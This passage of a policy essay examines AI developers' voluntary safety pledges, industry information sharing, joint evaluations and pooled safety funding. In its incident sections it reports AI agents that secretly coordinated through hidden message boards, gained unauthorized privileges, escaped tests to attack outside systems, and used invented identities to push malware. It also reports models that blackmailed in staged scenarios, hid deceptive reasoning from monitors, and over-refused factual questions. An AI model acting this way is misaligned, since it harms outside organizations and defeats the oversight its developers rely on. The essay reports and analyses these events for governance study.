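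A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of how well companies guard their weights. The low score on bounties is stronger evidence of failure, because a reward for reporting flaws is useless if nobody knows about it.

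The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety groups, although its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation.

The study also cannot show that the pledge changed any company's behaviour, because it includes no companies that refused to sign. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that signatories publish, six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

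### Seoul and the promise of a safety framework

A promise made to a particular recipient is easier to check, because the recipient knows whether it was kept. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

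At the next summit, in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a pledge with a deadline, on 21 May 2024. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the first 16 signatories. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Inflection AI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver and Samsung Electronics. The UK government's page of the same title (2024) shows that more had joined by 7 February 2025.

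Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and it had to be possible to assess whether a model had crossed one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. This promise goes well beyond anything in the White House text, since keeping it could mean giving up a model while rivals continued to develop theirs.

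The latest independent review of company practice is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It covers nine companies, seven of them among the first Seoul signatories. Five of those seven (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published frameworks. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) had none sixteen months after the deadline, and the reviewers urged Mistral to publish a full one. The index describes the situation in June 2026, so it doesn't show how many of the five had frameworks ready in time for the Paris summit.

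Some of the published frameworks would do little to stop a dangerous release. The reviewers found that xAI's procedures don't link crossing a threshold to any decision about deployment. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

Developers have kept the promise to stop less well than the promise to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their red lines, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text contains no exception for competitors, but it lets a company's approach "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly. A developer can therefore remove the substance of the promise and still claim to have kept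 it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

Even so, the frameworks may prove to be Seoul's most lasting result. The companies were publishing fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached, which suggests that regulators now expect these once-voluntary documents.

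### Grading safety practice as a whole

The 2026 AI Safety Index covers more than what companies promised. A panel of seven experts graded each company on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a company survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 (a C+), OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 (both a C) on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

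The area grades resemble the pattern in the White House study. The highest grade in any area was a B+, in information sharing, which no company failed. In existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, the best grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed. Developers seem more willing to describe their practices than to accept limits on them.

These grades are judgements, and the panel members chose their own weights. At least one of them, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The panel graded against absolute standards, so a C+ doesn't show what share of its promises a company kept. A company that promised little and did slightly more would still get a bad grade.

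### Responsible Care

Neither set of scores can show what would have happened without the pledges. Estimating that requires a comparison with companies that did not join and measurements from before the pledge began, both of which are available for the American chemical industry.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how much. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment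 that no outsider had to verify. By 2000, when King and Lenox published their study of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

The study used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members of the programme polluted more than comparable non-members at the start and then improved more slowly. After 1990 the rest of the industry improved faster than before, while the members' rate of improvement did not increase.

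It is not certain that members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant, in large part because this method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. But the programme was meant to make members improve faster than non-members, and none of the analyses showed that they did.

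King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company could point to the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. The shared standard also created a "smoke screen" that made careless companies harder to tell from careful ones. Total toxic emissions nearly halved over the period, but in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributes the industry's long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

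The industry later added outside verification to the programme, along with a system for disciplining companies that fell short. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that members have since become more likely to run management systems that reduce toxic chemicals, and he thinks the new rules helped. The nuclear industry's scheme had a means of enforcement much earlier. Its institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

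AI developers differ from chemical companies in ways that could make them more or less likely to keep joint pledges. Only a handful are at the frontier, so each can watch the others closely, as nuclear operators could. A catastrophe might also harm them directly, while pollution hurt chemical companies mostly through their reputation. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, and nothing comparable restrains AI companies. There is also no public register of AI risk like the one for chemical emissions. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and frontier AI is currently one of them.

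### When a broken promise becomes deception

The White House and Seoul texts contain no penalties, but American consumer law can provide one. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

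If a developer tells customers that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one that no outsider has tested, the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case over the false claim even though no law required the test. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that President Trump called the September 2026 accord with the White House "morally" binding. In principle, the accord could gain legal force in the same way if a signatory advertised compliance and didn't comply.

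Much of the language in joint pledges is too vague to support a deception case. The Seoul signatories agreed "to work toward information sharing", and it would be hard to prove that a company had not done so. Their safety frameworks are a better basis for a case because they contain specific statements about tests and safeguards. A developer could still argue that it had announced a change before acting on it, or that customers don't choose a chatbot for its safety framework. Rivals that kept the same pledge can't sue under the Act because only the Commission enforces it. Since the ban on deception doesn't require companies to make promises, only not to make false ones, a cautious lawyer has a reason to recommend promising less.

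The Federal Trade Commission has examined OpenAI's public claims before. In July 2023 it sent the company a 20-page letter about possible "unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" (Fortune, 2023). The letter requested the kind of evidence a deception case needs. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* notes that the Commission asked for all advertisements and public statements about what OpenAI's products could do, what it had disclosed about their risks, and any research on how consumers understood them.

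A wider investigation, covering OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, began in the summer of 2026, after AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside websites. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that the Commission confirmed the investigation on 30 September but did not say whether it had found any violations. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that each demand runs to more than 50 pages, that third-party AI organizations will also receive demands, and that the Commission plans to make top executives testify. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the same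 day. They allege that the company misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

In mid-October, the Commission was still gathering evidence for the federal investigation. Its demands cover marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards, so it will be able to compare what the two companies told the public with what they knew internally. Wang's team could not make this comparison because it worked only from published documents.

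## Industry forums and the sharing of safety information

Frontier developers build similar systems and test them in similar ways, so one company's accident can be a useful warning to the others. But a developer learns of a rival's security failure only if the rival discloses it or the news gets out, because it can't demand the rival's internal records as the Federal Trade Commission can.

### Two industry bodies

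The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, is the older of the two main bodies. It brings AI companies together with universities, charities and media organizations, and publishes general guidance on responsible AI. Members can discuss principles in a group that broad, but few companies would show so many outsiders a working method for getting past their models' safeguards.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, listed the same six members in his June 2026 testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). They did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese company.

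According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must be able to build frontier models or deploy them at scale, publicly acknowledge that they pose risks, and publish guidelines for managing those risks. It must also support outside research, commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company almost a year behind the leaders could qualify. If Amodei's estimate of how far Chinese developers trail the leaders is right, that could include some of them.

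Members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. Its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum has a policy against lobbying. It manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, but most of its output is written guidance. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, on subjects such as biological risk and the security of AI agents.

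The Forum has since released a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for unlocking abilities that a model's safeguards are meant to block. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the scale, which combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. Without a common scale, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and waste time on less dangerous ones. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December.

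### The agreement of March 2025

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in models or their safeguards, such as jailbreaks, or data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
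- **Threats:** who is trying to break into or manipulate frontier models, and how.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

Suppose that Northfield and Calder, two of the invented companies from the slowdown example, belong to the Forum and that Osprey does not. Northfield finds a jailbreak that makes its model plan an attack on a power grid. The agreement covers vulnerabilities like this one, so Northfield can share the details with Calder in confidence. Calder can then try the jailbreak on its own model and fix any weakness it finds. Osprey's model may have the same weakness, but Osprey doesn't get the warning.

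Calder may use the information only for purposes related to safety or security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. These limits should reassure a company that fears helping a competitor, but the protection is imperfect. If Northfield reports that its new model has a dangerous ability, Calder also learns that the ability is within reach, and the limits can't remove that knowledge.

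The Forum says the agreement "enables" members to share information, and its public accounts mention no duty to report and no penalty for failing to. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also announced plans for a pilot with companies outside the Forum. The May brief says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but doesn't describe any of them. Neither document says how many warnings were sent, which members sent them or how quickly anyone acted on them.

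Some of this secrecy is sensible, because publishing jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many warnings each member sends every year without revealing any methods. That would at least show whether a company was receiving warnings without sending any.

The best-documented use of the arrangement concerns the copying of models. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a more powerful one in breach of its owner's terms of service. Copying is a safety problem because, as Meserole told Congress, a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. It is also a commercial problem because the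 copies compete with the originals. Each company benefits from the others' information, and none has to admit to a mistake. The exchange shows that rivals can use the channel when their interests coincide, but it is weak evidence of whether they would report their own failures.

### Why pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots. American regulators responded with a national scheme for reporting near-misses. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

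Companies in many industries have a similar tradition of exchanging warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres, usually non-profits that they run jointly. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) reports on a new one, founded by eight communications companies that include direct competitors such as AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile.

| | Pilots' reports | Cybersecurity centres | Frontier Model Forum |
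|---|---|---|---|
| **Anonymity** | NASA removes names before it shares a report | Some centres let members send warnings anonymously | Hard to provide with only six members |
| **Legal protection** | The regulator can't use a report to punish the pilot, except in cases of accident or crime | A 2015 law blocks some lawsuits over shared threat data | A private agreement can't bind regulators or courts |
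| **Intermediary** | NASA, which can't punish pilots | Usually a non-profit run by members | A non-profit run by members |
| **Benefit to the reporter** | Often a waiver of penalties for an unintended violation | Warnings from other members | Warnings from other members |

Anonymity is the hardest of these features to copy. A report from one pilot among many thousands is difficult to trace, but an account of an accident at one of six AI companies could identify the company even without naming it. Pilots also decide for themselves whether to report, and are personally given legal protection. Under the Forum's agreement, companies rather than individuals share information, so an engineer who wants to warn a rival's engineers may first have to convince managers and lawyers.

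Those lawyers have good reason to hesitate while the Federal Trade Commission is collecting documents about security incidents. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will withhold information if they think sharing it could lead to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act was close to expiring when an American AI task force met on 12 November to discuss reporting AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Even if Congress renews the law, it's unclear how far it would protect a developer that reports its own agents' misbehaviour, because the law is about cyber threats.

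The US government has created a separate channel, Gold Eagle, for software flaws that AI systems discover. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, AI developers and critical infrastructure operators can take part voluntarily, and federal agencies help check the flaws and distribute fixes. This could prevent some attacks, but the channel is for software flaws, and a developer losing control of its agents is a different kind of failure.

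The Forum does better on reciprocity, because all six members build or deploy advanced models and each should have something useful to offer the others. However, the new communications centre has the companies' security chiefs on its board, while four of the six people on the Forum's board at the time of its 2025 report worked in policy or public affairs. The difference may not matter much day to day, since the Forum says its agreement connects the teams that work on the technical problems.

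### Who told whom in 2026

In 2026 several developers' AI agents entered outside systems during tests. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* describes an earlier warning sign. Agents in separate tests at OpenAI had been leaving messages for one another since May. On 4 July they caused an outage, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator privileges on an internal system. It revoked the privileges, repaired the system and continued training. Within days the agents built a new message board, and they later reached the internet. OpenAI researchers described these events in a talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference.

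The July outage was the kind of near miss that pilots report. Other developers would have wanted to know that agents in supposedly separate tests could find one another and work together. OpenAI may have warned them in confidence, but there is no public record that it did.

Anthropic seems to have started looking for similar problems only after the attack. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that the Hugging Face incident prompted a review at Anthropic, which found three cases of its Claude models gaining unauthorized access to real systems from badly configured tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the company searched 141,000 transcripts using an AI agent that missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic identified the missing transcripts in August while assembling material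 for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic could hardly have warned anyone in January about an incident it hadn't noticed, but a warning from OpenAI in early July might have led it to start its review sooner.

Outside evaluators can spot a pattern across companies. On 5 August, Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. An institute that tests several developers' models could pass a warning from one company to the rest, much as NASA does for airlines. Anthropic gave more details of one case on 23 October. Its Mythos 5 model had invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

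Some of the organizations affected learned what had happened late, or from someone other than the developer:

- **Germany:** OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring but did not disclose it, according to Reuters' reporting in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The company later said that the episode was not a security incident.
- **Canada:** On 28 September the research group Transluce told the Canadian government about failed attempts to hack its national library and archive on 28 May and 9 June, the Associated Press reports. Transluce thought the activity resembled that of OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently link it to them.
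- **Australia:** OpenAI apologized for unauthorized access to a government system and for notifying the authorities late, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026).

It's unclear whether any developer used the Forum to warn another about these incidents. The Forum's agreement may not fit them well. A break-in by an AI agent could count as a capability of concern, but none of the agreement's three categories explicitly covers a developer's own mistakes, such as accidentally connecting a test to the internet. Yet the Forum's May brief says that voluntary sharing is generally the best way to deal with near-misses.

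OpenAI responded by disclosing more publicly. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models behaving in unexpected or concerning ways. Any employee can now flag an incident for review. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify someone outside the company.

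Public reports have an advantage over the Forum's channel because they also reach SpaceXAI, Chinese developers and the organizations whose systems agents might enter. But a company can't safely publish every detail of an attack, so developers still need a private channel. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that, 18 months after the Forum's members signed their agreement, OpenAI said the industry had no common standard for disclosing such incidents and that the company wanted to develop one with other developers and regulators.

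Australia plans to make some of this reporting compulsory. ASPI says the government wants developers to report incidents involving rogue agents to both the affected organization and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that companies will share less with one another if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. American aviation avoids much of this problem by requiring airlines to report accidents to government investigators while letting pilots report near-misses in confidence. Under similar rules for AI, OpenAI would have to tell a government that its agents had broken into an official website, but could warn Anthropic about an outage like the one on 4 July without risking a penalty.

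## Joint research and pooled funding

Developers can share safety research more easily than they can report accidents or delay models. Publishing a new safety method usually brings a company credit, while reporting an accident embarrasses it. A developer that delays a model loses ground to its rivals, but one that publishes a test for deceptive behaviour can still use it, and others can copy it for far less than it cost to invent. The developer also gains if rivals use the test, since a disaster caused by a rival's model could harm everyone or bring harsh new laws for the whole industry.

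When copying a method costs little, companies are also tempted to free-ride on each other's research. If Northfield can use Calder's methods for free, it has less reason to pay for its own research. Pooled funding is one way to address this, because every company contributes to work that all of them can use.

Companies are less willing to share safety methods that also improve their products. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. It later helped turn raw language models into ChatGPT. A method that stops a model from inventing facts also has both safety and commercial value, because customers will pay for accuracy. A company loses little by sharing a better way to catch a model that sabotages its own safety tests, because few customers would notice the improvement.

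### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. To reduce the chance of misunderstandings, the companies exchanged results before publishing both reports on 27 August.

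All six models were already on sale, and the testers reached them through public APIs. Each company relaxed some external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves and don't show how ChatGPT or the Claude app treated ordinary users.

| Tester | Finding about the rival's models | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as recipes for bombs | Filters outside the model might have stopped this in practice |
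| Anthropic | o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs of a staged scenario, and o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models, so the rates aren't comparable with Claude's |
| OpenAI | The Claude models refused as many as 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy | The models could not look anything up |
| OpenAI | The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini | In one of the two tests, most of the gap came from an automatic grader's mistakes |
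| OpenAI | Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least across 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | OpenAI had designed most of the scenarios to trip up its own smaller models |

Anthropic found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". It judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. Of the six models, all except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Publishing results this favorable to a competitor suggests that Anthropic wanted more than good publicity.

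The testers sometimes handled the other company's models badly. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of Anthropic's transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. Anthropic also could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI read Claude's reasoning and published extracts.

How much the companies learned is less clear. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings largely matched its own research priorities and that it had already seen similar strengths in its reasoning models. It found the unusual scenarios more novel, such as those that tempt a model to report wrongdoing to the press. Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain "a small part" of its safety testing because they take a lot of organizing. It thought publishing its tests for anyone to use would reach more developers.

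In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a second exercise on firmer terms. The agreement would have been legally binding, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the talks took place earlier in the year and that the deal excluded unreleased models.

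Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint describes the negotiations as still under way, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits Ehsan's version better.

Ehsan suggests some possible obstacles. One is distillation, since a tester could use a rival's answers to train its own model. That worry seems weak here because the deal covered only models that paying customers can already query. Liability is a more plausible obstacle. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. A competitor's written warning would be awkward evidence in court even if the model was already on sale.

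Developers can test rivals' public models without any agreement. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on its own models and on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The 2025 agreement also provided for relaxed filters and a chance to correct mistakes before publication. An agreement covering unreleased models would be far more useful because the developer could fix problems before release, but it would also expose more secrets.

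### A joint paper on written reasoning

Researchers from rival companies can also publish together without their employers signing an agreement. In July 2025, about 40 researchers from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A person or another AI system can read it for signs that the model plans to deceive someone.

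The researchers warned that developers could easily lose this safeguard. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them. Newer designs might also do more of their reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read. The researchers therefore asked developers to measure how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results when they release the model, and consider them in decisions about training and release.

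In OpenAI's half of the cross-test, o3 usually wrote openly about its plans to lie, but Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even while it deceived. A monitor that worked well on o3 might therefore miss the same behaviour in Opus 4.

OpenAI followed part of the advice in December 2025, when it published 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. It also described a "monitorability tax": a developer can sometimes get equally good answers with more readable reasoning by letting a smaller model think for longer, but this uses more computing power. Publishing a test requires little of a developer, but acting on a bad result may mean giving up a faster or cheaper design while rivals keep theirs. Developers then face the problem of restraint again, and a paper signed by individual researchers doesn't bind their employers.

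That choice was already an issue by September 2026. Mint reported concern about recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers. The technique can make a model more capable but also harder to monitor.

Smaller collaborations avoid this conflict. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, to generate more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles. They found contradictions and ambiguities in the written rules that developers give their models, and developers can fix these without slowing down.

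### How much money the companies pool

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first, with advice from a committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grant-makers. The fund has supported outside research on testing models for biological and cyber risks, among other subjects.

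The fund's starting sum is very little money for the companies involved. It equals roughly two hours of research and development spending at Google's parent, Alphabet, which spent about $45 billion in 2023. Much of Alphabet's research has nothing to do with AI, but the fund also had several other contributors. Meta's pay package for Ruoming Pang was worth about twenty times the fund's starting sum.

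The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million, is larger and government-led. The institute selects the grants with an expert advisory board. Anthropic was an early backer, and Amazon's cloud business provides computing power. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI joined, OpenAI with £5.6 million, which brought the total to £27 million. The institute announced the project's first grants the same month, to 60 projects in eight countries, so it is too early to judge most of the results.

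The whole project, at about $36 million, is less than 0.05% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its stock market listing that November. It is also about the size of a single grant to Redwood Research, the non-profit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, made the $36 million grant.

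Companies commit much larger sums when they keep control of them. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to examine its safety practices, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two firms each plan to put $1 billion or more into AI safety within five years. That averages at least $200 million a year per firm, but the money is not a common fund for the industry. The small size of pooled funds suggests that the companies have not solved the free-riding problem. It does not prove that developers neglect safety, since they do most of their safety research in-house.

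### A joint laboratory

More ambitiously, rivals could share a laboratory or computing power. Felstead suggests that developers could build models together purely for safety tests, and give one another access to computing infrastructure for safety work. This would help smaller developers and make it harder for managers to cut safety research when computing power runs short.

The best precedent is SEMATECH, which 14 American chipmakers, including Intel and IBM, founded in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japan. The members put in about $100 million a year, and the Defense Department matched it. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a cap of $15 million. Members also lent engineers to the laboratory in Austin, Texas. Only American-owned companies could join, and SEMATECH turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary.

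SEMATECH's members were reluctant to share their best manufacturing methods with one another, so the consortium worked on general techniques and increasingly paid outside suppliers to develop better equipment that every member could buy. Three dissatisfied members left in the early 1990s, and T. J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chipmaker Cypress, complained that the consortium favoured large companies.

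American chipmakers overtook Japan's in world sales in 1993, and SEMATECH gave up federal funding after 1996. Supporters credit it with the recovery, but a trade agreement with Japan, Korean competition in memory chips and Intel's success with microprocessors also contributed. In *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members with other American chip companies and estimated that membership reduced a company's research spending by about 9%. This suggests that members stopped paying separately for work they could do once together.

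This result was efficient for chipmakers, but it could be good or bad for AI safety. Developers that stop duplicating one another's tests might put the savings into new safety research or into building more capable models faster. A joint laboratory would therefore need a rule that members may not cut their own safety budgets, and someone would have to check their accounts.

A fee like SEMATECH's would also raise far more than the current funds. At 1% of revenue, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would owe $200 million a year, although SEMATECH's cap would reduce that to $15 million. Deciding what the laboratory may work on is harder than funding it. SEMATECH worked on chip equipment, which was useful to every member and didn't reveal how any of them designed its chips. Shared tests, monitoring tools and secure computing facilities might play the same role in AI. Research that needs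 the companies' newest models would mean trusting a common laboratory with their most valuable secrets, and would give thieves a single place to attack.

Plans under discussion in late 2026 are more modest. OpenAI announced in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Common standards could make test results easier to compare, but they wouldn't fund the research behind the tests.

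### Whether developers' money weakens the research

The best evidence on what happens when companies fund research into their own products comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. AI developers have a similar interest in tests that make their models look safe. They have less reason to want flattering results from basic research, such as work on detecting deception, because they need methods that work.

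Funders can also influence research by choosing its subject. Developers may readily support research on better monitoring but not a study of whether they should stop training larger models. A pooled fund makes researchers less dependent on any one company, but it doesn't help if none of the contributors want a particular question studied. The Alignment Project has an advantage here because a public body chooses which projects to fund.

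Contracts can protect research findings from a funder's influence. In November 2026, OpenAI gave $2 million to a research network on AI and children. Under the terms, research teams control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Outside evaluators have had more difficulty getting similar protection. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

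Commercial ties can matter as much as grants. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Philanthropic money reduces these conflicts but doesn't always remove them. Stan reports that the next wave of independent safety funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Researchers who never take a grant from a developer may still rely on donors whose wealth depends on the developers' share prices.

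## Promises to stop competing and assist a rival

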